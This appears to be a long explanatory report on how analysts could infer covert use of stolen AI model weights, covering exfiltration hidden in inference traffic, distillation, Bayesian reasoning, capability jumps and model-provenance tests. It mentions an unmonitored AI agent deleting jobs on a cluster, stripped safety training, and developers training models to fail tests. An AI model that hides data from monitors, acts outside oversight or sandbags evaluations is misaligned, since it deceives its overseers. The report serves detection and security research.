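# Inferring covert use of stolen AI weights from its visible effects

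## What is being inferred, and from what evidence?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by running huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the numbers until the model predicts well. The resulting file is terabytes in size for the largest models, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not release the weights of their best models. They keep them on servers they control and sell access, letting customers send prompts and get replies.

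If a state or a rival company secretly copied such a file and hid its use of the model, the owner might not know, and outsiders would have to infer what had happened from its effects. These might include a laggard's sudden gain in capability, a product that behaves suspiciously like another company's, or a hacking campaign that seems beyond its operators' abilities. Such effects are downstream indicators, as distinct from traces of the break-in or signs of the data centre that hosts the copy. Most downstream indicators also have explanations that involve no stolen weights, and some of those explanations involve no wrongdoing at all.

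### Why a copy is valuable, and why its owner may not miss it

In a study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) described them as the "crown jewels" of an AI company. They are the product of everything expensive about a model: the computing, the training data and the engineers' improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who holds the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, and the computing to run it. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, but thought that a thief might work it out from them anyway. It put the computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words). At half a cent per thousand tokens,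 GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, though these 2024 figures are no guide to current prices.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor their services for abuse, but neither safeguard holds once a thief has the weights. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk, the executive director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, said his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

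Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner won't find anything missing. RAND expected the size of frontier models to help defenders, because moving terabytes of data is conspicuous. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a company serving customers has to send a lot of data out of its data centres, often hundreds of gigabytes a day, and an attacker who controls a server can hide fragments of the weights in normal-looking replies. They estimate that a one-terabyte model could leak in about a day through a service that sends out a thousand gigabytes daily. Their proposed checking method would extend this to more than 200 days, though they tested it only on much smaller models. A leak that slow may not be worthwhile, since the model could be obsolete before the thief has all of it. But an attacker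 who takes a small piece from each of 10,000 servers at once may finish before any human can intervene.

Victims of state hackers rarely find out, according to the Palisade talk. The claim rests on a comparison of leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) files with public disclosures, in which most of the targets in the files never came up in public. Because this is a speaker's summary of one agency's record, it is better evidence that discovery is rare than of any particular rate.

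rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own 186-page document, picks out two smaller incidents at Anthropic in 2026. In April, contractors at data-labelling firms got hold of a key to Anthropic's service and could reach models including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, though they took no weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so it was unaware of the access for nearly all of those two weeks. In the other incident, an AI agent that the company's monitoring did not cover deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic learned of this only from the damage, which makes it a small, internal example of discovery by effect.

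### What a thief can do with the copy

The possible uses differ in how much of the model they put in front of strangers. From the most visible to the least:

1. Sell it as a product. Any customer then has query access, the ability to send the suspect model prompts of one's own choosing and read its replies, and can compare it with the original.
2. Run cyber operations. Outsiders cannot question the model, but victims have logs and malicious code to examine, and a strong motive to examine them.
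3. Run influence operations. The text is public, yet readers have text-only access, and few of them have any reason to ask which machine wrote a given post.
4. Serve state agencies, for instance by translating intercepted messages or sorting surveillance data. The output stays inside government, so only a leak or a defector is likely to expose it.
5. Speed up the thief's own AI research. Outsiders see nothing until the thief's later models improve, and those models may improve for many other reasons.
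6. Use the model as a teacher. The thief has the stolen model write training material and trains a new model on it. The stolen copy never leaves the building, and the model that does has weights of its own.

This list ranks uses by visibility, and ranking them by harm would give a different order. A patient thief would probably prefer the less visible uses, where a military or research programme may well gain more than a chatbot could earn. The absence of a suspicious product on the market is therefore little reassurance. Even when a product does appear, it helps little if the owner never released the stolen model, because outsiders have no original to compare it with.

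Most of these uses do not require stolen weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people abused Claude, the company's family of models, through Anthropic's service. According to CyberScoop's summary, the cases fall into seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance and the training of rival models on Claude's output. An observer who saw only the results would find it hard to tell whether the people responsible had the model's weights or were using the service.

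### Six explanations for the same effect

Stolen weights are therefore one of six candidates. In this case, the suspect has the weights file, runs it on its own chips, and needs nothing more from the owner.

The next is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires access to the outputs but not the weights, and it can pass on a good deal of the original model's ability and style. It is also a legitimate research technique. The dispute is over distilling models covertly and against their terms of use. CNN reported in September 2026 that US agencies had accused Chinese firms of doing this on an "industrial scale", which Chinese officials deny.

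Somebody may also be using the owner's service under a false name or with a stolen key. US agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that users in China use to get around American companies' geographic restrictions. The clearest example of what disguised access allows is from September 2025. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports Anthropic's claim that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic could see this because it ran the service. If it had not looked, the victims would have faced an operation of frontier quality and might reasonably have wondered whose model was behind it. The Chinese embassy called the attribution unfounded, and independent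 agencies had not confirmed it at the time.

A fourth possibility is an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Running one is usually legal, and the developer has no record of who does. In a joint November report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. As the best open-weight models improve, strong performance becomes weaker evidence of theft.

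Thieves can also steal methods without taking the weights. An architecture or training technique is so little information that, as RAND noted, it can leave a company in an engineer's head, and many more employees need to know it than need to read the weights. A laboratory that acquires such secrets still has to pay for its own training run. Its progress may look abrupt, but it has no copy of anyone else's model, so a test for copying would correctly come back negative.

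Lastly, the suspect may have improved its models independently. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports security researchers' judgement that a model released by the Chinese company Zhipu AI in June 2026 equals the latest American models at finding security bugs but trails them in other tasks. The House committee maintains that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, while China's Foreign Ministry credits self-reliance. Zhipu's result on its own does not favour either account.

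These explanations can be true together. A company might distil a rival's model, hire the rival's engineers and do good work of its own, all in the same year. The question is therefore whether stolen weights played any part, or whether the other explanations account for everything.

### Weighing the explanations by odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a form that suits comparisons of this sort:

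posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds one gives to an explanation, against a rival, before counting the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Writing T for theft of weights, D for distillation and E for the evidence:

P(T | E) / P(D | E) = [P(T) / P(D)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | D)]

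In an example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks a new chatbot is twenty times as likely to have been trained on a well-known American model's replies (distillation) as to run on that model's stolen weights, so her prior odds of theft are 1 to 20. She first finds that the chatbot uses the American model's turns of phrase and sometimes gives that model's name as its own. She judges this 80 percent likely under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 20. She then finds that the two models agree closely on strange prompts that hardly any customer would send. She judges this 60 percent likely under theft and 6 percent likely under distillation, a ratio of 10. The odds move to 10 to 20, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third if theft and distillation are the only candidates.

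Her first finding cannot help her choose between these two explanations, however damning it looks, because it is equally probable under both. More evidence of this kind would not help either. But the finding does count against independent progress. If a company working alone would produce such a mimic only 2 percent of the time, the finding is 40 times as probable under theft as under independent progress (0.8 / 0.02). The strength of a piece of evidence therefore depends on which explanations are being compared.

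The absence of visible signs changes the odds in the same way. If covert use would produce a visible sign within a year in only one case out of five (again an invented figure), then a year without any sign has a probability of 0.8 under covert use and, ignoring false alarms, 1 without it. Such a year therefore multiplies the odds of covert use by 0.8, which lowers them only slightly. When there are several indicators, multiplying their ratios as if they were independent can greatly overstate the evidence.

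### What was publicly known at the end of 2026

The record of past thefts is the obvious starting point for the prior odds, but it is thin. In 2024 RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. The two are a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both leaks became known because the files were in circulation. Neither resembles a state taking a copy and keeping it secret, and a public record would miss a successful theft of that kind.

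A second source for the prior is how hard the theft would be. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and proposed five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. Rinberg and colleagues summarise what a company can expect to withstand at each:

| Security level | What the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts |
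| 2 | Most professional opportunists, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur has under a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has over an 80 percent chance. These figures are rounded averages of expert opinion, not measurements.

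In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which carries the Reuters account, adds that the claim came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has looked into how both companies protect themselves, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3 (quoted in Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anthropic's own admission is stronger evidence than either, since a company has little to gain from making it. In its August risk report, the company said that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel techniques, and that no frontier developer met that bar. The Palisade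 speaker, who had earlier worked on Anthropic's security, guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. If that guess and the 2026 estimate are both about right, the defences have improved by at most one level in almost three years.

At the end of April, Senator Banks's office (2026) published letters asking nine AI companies whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about threats. Further questions from Senator Banks's office (2026), dated 6 August, covered models that companies use internally and have not disclosed, including how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful ones. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies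 are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

All this shows that there is an opportunity, but not that anyone has taken it. American agencies and the House committee have strong reason to publicise a theft of weights if they can prove one, yet the September advisory accuses Chinese firms of distillation, and none of the committee's five headline findings alleges stolen weights. This is only weak evidence against theft, because the committee's report also has a classified annex. The simplest reading is that distillation has so far been cheaper and less risky than theft. But according to the blogger's summary, Anthropic argues that the incentive to steal weights grows as companies verify customers more strictly and make distillation harder. If so, the prior odds of theft should rise over the coming years even if no new case comes to light.

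### Why it matters for a limit on training

An international agreement to restrain AI development would probably limit the computing used for training, because large training runs are expensive and hard to hide. Stealing a trained model gets around such a limit. The thief gains the capability without a training run for inspectors to find, and running the model for one research group or intelligence service takes a small fraction of the computing used to train it. Serving millions of users or running a great many copies at once would still require a large number of chips. A cap on training would also close one more legitimate route to a strong model and so, by the reasoning Anthropic applies to distillation, make theft more tempting.

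The parties to such an agreement would therefore want to know whether a member's unexpected abilities came from a hidden training run, a stolen model or neither. If they overlook a theft, the limit will constrain only the members that comply with it, but the agreement may collapse if they accuse a government that had only downloaded an open-weight model, which the agreement allowed.

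## Does a rival's sudden jump in capability point to theft?

A sudden jump in capability is weak evidence of theft on its own, even when a company that has trailed for years catches up in a single release. Leading and trailing developers are usually only months apart, so catching up takes a modest jump, and developers who had no better model to steal have made jumps of that size.

### Measuring a jump

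A jump is a gain beyond what the rival's own record would lead one to expect, so measuring it takes a yardstick and a trend. The yardstick is usually a set of benchmarks, the standard tests on which evaluators score models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The analyst draws a line through the rival's past scores, extends it to the date of the new release, and compares:

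unexplained gain = new score − (last score + rate of progress × time since the last release)

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, releases often enough to show how this works. Epoch scored successive versions of Kimi at 141.2 in September 2025, 145.6 in November and 148.2 in late January 2026. That is about 7 points in 144 days, or 18 points a year. At that rate, a version released in April would score 152.3, and K2.6, released that month, scored 151.6. Moonshot's gain of more than 10 points in under eight months was therefore slightly smaller than its earlier trend predicted, so there was no unexpected jump to explain.

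The forecast itself has large errors. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than any unexpected jump an analyst is likely to be looking for, though comparing models on the same tests removes some of that error. The public also sees progress in jumps, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A laboratory improves its models continuously but outsiders see only the releases, so a company that waits nine months between models will seem to leap further than one that releases a model every few weeks.

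### How far rivals trail in 2026

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the overall record was not significantly better. This rule is lenient, because a model counts as having caught up even if its estimated score is a little lower. If the open-weight model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. In an analysis published in October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at three months.

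American companies publish some of their models' weights and Chinese companies withhold some of theirs, so open-weight models and Chinese models are not the same group. For Chinese models, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, on nine benchmarks covering cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the benchmarks before seeing any results and ran the published weights on its own servers. To combine the scores, it used a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. The chance that model i solves task j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's ability,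 δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 14 times as high. CAISI judged V4 to be level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. American models have tended to lead by roughly eight months in CAISI's tests, so V4 was on trend by this measure. DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks put V4 beside models only two months old, so anyone relying on DeepSeek's figures would have seen a six-month leap that CAISI did not find.

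CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had claimed a position between two much newer Anthropic models for coding. The two CAISI evaluations share several tests, and the contrast between the public ones and PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, is striking:

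| Benchmark (percent) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, public science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME, public mathematics problems | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public software repairs | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| PortBench, private software translation | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |

The Chinese models match or nearly match the American ones on public tests, but on PortBench, which is private, they score little more than half as much as GPT-5.5. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, and some public questions may have ended up in training data. An unaltered copy of GPT-5.5 would get the same score as GPT-5.5 on PortBench too, so these results are good evidence that neither Chinese product is such a copy. They do not rule out a copy of an older or weaker model.

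Other measures differ even on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by 3 percent on a benchmark called LiveBench, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag might grow to nine months, as the United States restricted chip rentals and American companies made distillation harder. A comparison of public and private tests in *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An analyst who switches measures between releases can easily create the appearance of a jump in capability.

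### What a five-point surprise is worth

The highest score on Epoch's index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so a four-month lag equals about 5 points. Epoch directly measured a larger gap of 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. Most of the difference probably comes from the lenient rule for catching up that gives the four-month lag, since the stricter rule gives a six-month lag, which equals 7 to 7.5 points.

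Single releases have raised the record by about as much. OpenAI's o1-preview raised it by about 5.9 points in September 2024, and the full o1 raised it by another 6.1 in December. These were the first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI could hardly have taken them from a rival, because no rival was known to have anything better. Part of each gain was ordinary progress, since the trend alone would have added nearly 4 points in the three months between the two releases. But a lab that is behind and applies a new technique to an older model can gain the technique's whole benefit in one release, on top of any other progress it had not yet released.

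The more often innocent companies make sudden jumps, the less a jump points to theft. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced models. That makes about 14 company-years over 2025 and 2026, which produced at least two releases that startled the industry, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. If neither involved stolen weights, an innocent company makes such a jump in about one year out of seven. Even if a company with stolen weights were certain to make a jump every year, the likelihood ratio for theft could not exceed 7, which would move prior odds of 1 to 20 only to about 1 to 3. If such a company made one in just 35 percent of years (an invented figure), the ratio would fall to about 2.5 and the odds would move to 1 to 8. The count is crude because it relies on headlines instead of index points,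 but a jump would be strong evidence only if a more careful count found such jumps to be far rarer.

A larger jump would be stronger evidence of theft, but theft can only produce a jump of limited size. A thief who runs a copy of the best released model gains at most the gap between its own model and that one, currently about 8 points. If the rival's new model beats everything on the market, a stolen copy of a released model cannot fully explain it, and the thief would have to have taken something its owner had not yet released. The indicator therefore grows stronger as the gap grows. At a nine-month lag the gap would be about 11 points, and an overnight gain of that size would be much harder to attribute to luck.

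### Capability beyond a rival's computing power

The other form of the test sets a model's score against the computing that went into training it. Developers get better models mainly by using more computing, so a company with few chips and an excellent model seems to have had help. Researchers count training computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums a chip performs. These are some of Epoch's estimates:

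| Model | Released | ECI score | Training computing (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.0 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 142.0 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 500 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | August 2025 | 140.8 | 4.9 |
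| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 |

Alibaba's model came within 2 points of Grok 4 on about a hundredth of the computing. That alone is weak evidence of theft, because GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with less than a seventh of Grok's computing, and OpenAI built a small open-weight model that nearly matches DeepSeek's at about the same cost. Judged by capability relative to computing, almost every Chinese model is an anomaly, and so are some American ones. Epoch also labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and an estimate that is off by a factor of two or three would be enough to create or remove a suspicion.

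Some of the excess comes from the passage of time, because methods improve. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report based on language models from 2012 to 2023. A company that reaches a level two years after the leader should therefore need only about an eighth of the computing.

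Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses how a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling their models. According to the essay, invention is unlikely to favour the poorer company, and copying is too weak to cover a tenfold shortfall. Distillation is the most promising route. It might have the effect of several times the computing power across a broad range of tasks and much more on narrow ones, which would also help explain why a laggard's gains are uneven.

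A fourth way to beat the estimate is to have more chips than outsiders know of, by smuggling them in or renting them abroad. An inspector enforcing a limit on training would care about this at least as much as about theft.

### DeepSeek R1 as a test

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the industry, released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, four months after o1-preview. An Epoch analysis from that month, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that R1 rivalled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. The release shook stock markets around the world. Observers were surprised that a Chinese company had caught up so soon, and more surprised by how cheaply it had done so.

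Observers offered several explanations for DeepSeek's progress. One was its own engineering, including a way for a model to store what it has read in less memory and a new method of training by trial and error, both of which other researchers admired. Another was that OpenAI's o1 had demonstrated that reasoning models worked, so others knew what to aim for. American companies accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. Some analysts suspected that it had many more chips than it admitted.

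Most of these explanations have held up in part. In its newsletter, Epoch estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, and says many claims about R1's cheapness were overstated. Time accounts for some of the tenfold difference. GPT-4o, which Epoch assumes was the basis of o1, was eight months old when R1 appeared, long enough at RAND's rate to halve the computing required. Good engineering and some distillation could account for the remaining factor of five.

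R1's gain on the index looks ordinary too. DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, scored 133.1 in December 2024, and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2. That is a gain of 9 points in five months, compared with about 6 at the index's usual pace. The extra 3 points are less than OpenAI gained from its own move to reasoning.

By the end of 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had also released reasoning models that scored between 144 and 146 using similar amounts of computing. If R1 had depended on a stolen file, its rivals should have found it harder to follow. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so OpenAI could inspect them, and its later complaint was about distillation. None of this proves that DeepSeek never saw anyone else's weights, but the public record gives no reason to think it did. On present evidence, an analyst who had treated the January surprise as a sign of theft would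 have raised a false alarm.

Much the same happened with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release had reset the race overnight and that K3 beat the best American models at one kind of coding. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that K3 ranked third in the world on a widely followed index that month and ninth by September. Government testers found it well behind the leaders in cyber tasks. Extending Moonshot's own trend from K2.6 would have put K3 at about 156 on Epoch's index. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged it to be four to six months behind the best closed models, and those models had scored roughly 154 to 158 four to six months earlier. If he was right, K3 was about as capable as Moonshot's trend implied, and the release mostly shocked people who had not been following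 that trend.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many in Washington are still reacting to the "DeepSeek shock" and expect a hidden Chinese advantage, although evaluations have consistently found that China lags. Anyone who expects a hidden advantage will read too much into the next jump, including as evidence of theft.

### Stolen methods instead of stolen weights

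A rival might also have stolen the methods behind a model rather than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and engineers' heads, and the team identified 44 ways of getting at them. The experts it consulted rated recruiting insiders and exploiting careless staff as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Experts RAND had consulted earlier gave amateurs poor odds in a technical attack on weights. Before any benchmark results are considered, stolen methods should therefore be a good deal more likely than stolen weights.

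The gain could be just as large. At the rate of improvement RAND gives, better methods would take a little over two years to make up the tenfold shortfall that Epoch describes, and RAND's report warns that theft could compress years of progress. Epoch's essay is more sceptical about copying in general, because knowledge also flows from poorer companies to richer ones, which can read the poorer companies' papers and hire their researchers.

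Timing might distinguish theft of weights from theft of methods. A thief with the weights can match the stolen model as soon as it has the chips to run it. A thief with only the methods must get them working and then train its own model, and Epoch's essay supposes the training might take three months. But outsiders rarely know when a theft took place, so they usually can't measure the delay. The thief's later progress may be a better clue. Stolen methods can help a company surpass its victim, while a copied model stays at its original level until the thief learns to improve it. This clue becomes less useful over time, because a thief can learn some of the methods from the weights, as the RAND report notes.

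Companies can also acquire methods without stealing anything. Researchers change jobs, talk at conferences and work backwards from what a product can do. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this as the normal pattern in the field: one laboratory jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. That pattern would produce sudden gains a few months after another laboratory's breakthrough even without theft.

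### When the rival publishes little or nothing

Both tests need published scores, which a thief has little reason to provide. Epoch can rate only models with enough public benchmark results, and it notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes don't release their best models, for ordinary commercial or safety reasons. A stolen model that a state agency ran only for its own analysts would never appear on the index. Published scores are therefore a lower limit on a company's or country's AI capability.

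A developer can lower its model's scores with very little effort. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answers. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. A developer that wanted to look weaker could recommend poor settings, offer customers a cut-down version, or train the model to fail certain tests.

Publishing the weights makes such concealment harder, because evaluators can run the model themselves and choose their own settings. It would also let the victim compare the stolen weights with its own, so a thief would presumably keep its model closed. But a closed model is not suspicious in itself. Epoch's essay describes both Alibaba and Meta moving towards closed releases, and a company may do this because it would rather sell a model than give it away.

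Official assessments have also been slow to appear. Remler wrote in June that the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late, and recommended publishing them within 72 hours of a model's release. Assessments have since come faster. The GLM-5.2 report is dated three weeks after the model came out, and the British and American institutes described their first cyber results for K3 before its weights were due to be released.

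A careful thief could go further by using the stolen model only in private, to train its public models, and releasing the improvements gradually so that those models stay four months behind. The jump test would then find nothing in any single release. The compute test is more likely to work, because the thief would be using less computing power than it should need to stay that close. The chip restrictions and distillation defences of late 2026 offer a chance to try the compute test. Tom's Hardware expects them to push Chinese models back to as much as nine months behind. A company that stayed at four would deserve a closer look, starting with whether it had obtained more chips.

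## Can tests show that a product runs a copied model?

Benchmark scores and estimates of computing power only describe a company's progress. When the company sells its model, an analyst can send it prompts and compare its replies with the original's. If the company publishes the weights, or a court or inspector obtains them, the analyst can compare the two files. All these tests need access to the original, and the stronger ones need a full copy, so the tester is likely to be the original's owner or an agency working with the owner.

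In most of the tests, the analyst starts from a null hypothesis, an explanation she keeps unless the results would be very unlikely if it were true. The false-positive rate is how often she rejects a true null hypothesis, and the power is how often she rejects a false one. In some tests the null hypothesis is that the two models are the same, and she looks for differences. In others it is that the models are unrelated, and she looks for a resemblance that chance is unlikely to produce. An owner alleging theft needs the second kind, since a test of the first kind may find no difference simply because the analyst collected too few replies.

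### Comparing two models' writing

In 2024 many companies sold access to Meta's open-weight Llama models, and customers could not tell whether a host was running the published weights or a cheaper, altered version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test for this. Their null hypothesis is that the hosted model and the published one produce the same distribution of replies. The customer sends both models about 25 prompts, such as the opening of an encyclopaedia article to continue, and collects ten replies to each, or 250 from the suspect. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between models A and B is then:

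distance = average similarity within A's replies + average similarity within B's replies − 2 × average similarity between A's and B's replies

If A and B are the same model, replies resemble each other as much across the two sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To test whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the customer shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, she rejects the null hypothesis, which sets the false-positive rate at 5 percent.

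With ten replies per prompt, the researchers' test had a median power of 77.4 percent against models they had compressed or watermarked. It caught every swap of one model for another, except for about a quarter of the swaps within the Llama family. It also detected light retraining more than half the time, after as few as 42 training steps. The researchers checked 31 commercial services at a stricter 1 percent significance level, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights.

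In a theft investigation, this test is informative mainly when it finds no difference. Assuming that all 31 services ran some version of Meta's weights, the test labeled about a third of these openly declared copies as different from the original. A "different" result would therefore be only weak evidence against copying, reducing the odds to about 0.35 times what they were before the test. A "same" result would be much stronger evidence of copying, because models from different developers hardly ever passed as each other. But a thief who retrained the copy even lightly might well avoid that result.

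A later variant by Zhu and colleagues needs fewer replies from the suspect. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the test takes one reply per prompt from the suspect and about 100 from a reference model that the tester runs. It then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the suspect's reply among the 100. Under the null hypothesis, again that the two models are the same, the suspect's reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. An owner could run this test easily because it has the reference model and its probabilities, and so few queries might not attract attention.

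### Identifying a model from its answers

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) developed a classifier to help security testers identify which model runs inside an application. It picks the most likely model from a list after eight prompts. They chose prompts that distinguish models, including questions about who created the model, requests it should refuse, ethical questions and sentences in several languages. They sent these to 42 models under many combinations of settings and system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's text) and trained a small neural network on the replies. The network identified the right model 95.3 percent of the time with system prompts not used in training. Three prompts were enough for 90 percent accuracy.

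An owner's unreleased model would not be on such a list, but the owner could record its signature and add it. The classifier was 81 percent accurate on models that the researchers left out of training and added this way. A classifier has no null hypothesis and picks the nearest match on its list even when the true model is missing, so it could wrongly match an innocent product to the owner's model. The researchers' separate check for models missing from the list was right in just over 82 percent of cases.

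Asking a product which model it runs is an unreliable test. Pasquini and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the name DeepMind, and several others claimed to be ChatGPT. This usually happens because a developer trained its model on another model's output. A wrong name can still help identify a product, since each model tends to make its own mistakes.

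### Testing for descent

A thief is unlikely to leave the copy exactly as it was, so the owner usually has to ask whether the suspect descends from its model. This is the aim of the test that Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, proposed. They send the same random prompts to the suspect and the claimed parent, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and compare only the first token of each reply:

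agreement = prompts on which both models give the same first token / all prompts

Unrelated models sometimes agree, so no fixed level of agreement proves that one model descends from another. The researchers also measure how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of control models that cannot be its parents. Their null hypothesis is that the suspect is not especially close to the claimed parent. They reject it only if the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control.

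Tests can check whether one model was derived from another, and an owner would need only query access to the suspect model. On more than 600 small models, the largest with 4 billion weights, 90 to 95 percent of the parent-child pairs the tests identified were real, and the tests found 80 to 90 percent of all true pairs. But models trained on similar data can agree without being related, and heavy retraining can hide a real relationship. Frontier developers train on much of the same public text and sometimes on one another's output, so an owner would need to use those developers' models as controls.

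The most accurate of these tests, from July 2026, uses a model's mistakes. Good models tend to give the same right answers, so shared right answers reveal little about ancestry. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam set and keep those that meet four conditions:

1. The owner's model gives a wrong answer.
2. It gives the same wrong answer when the options appear in a different order.
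3. It prefers that answer by a wide margin, so that a little retraining is unlikely to change it.
4. An unrelated model seldom gives the same answer.

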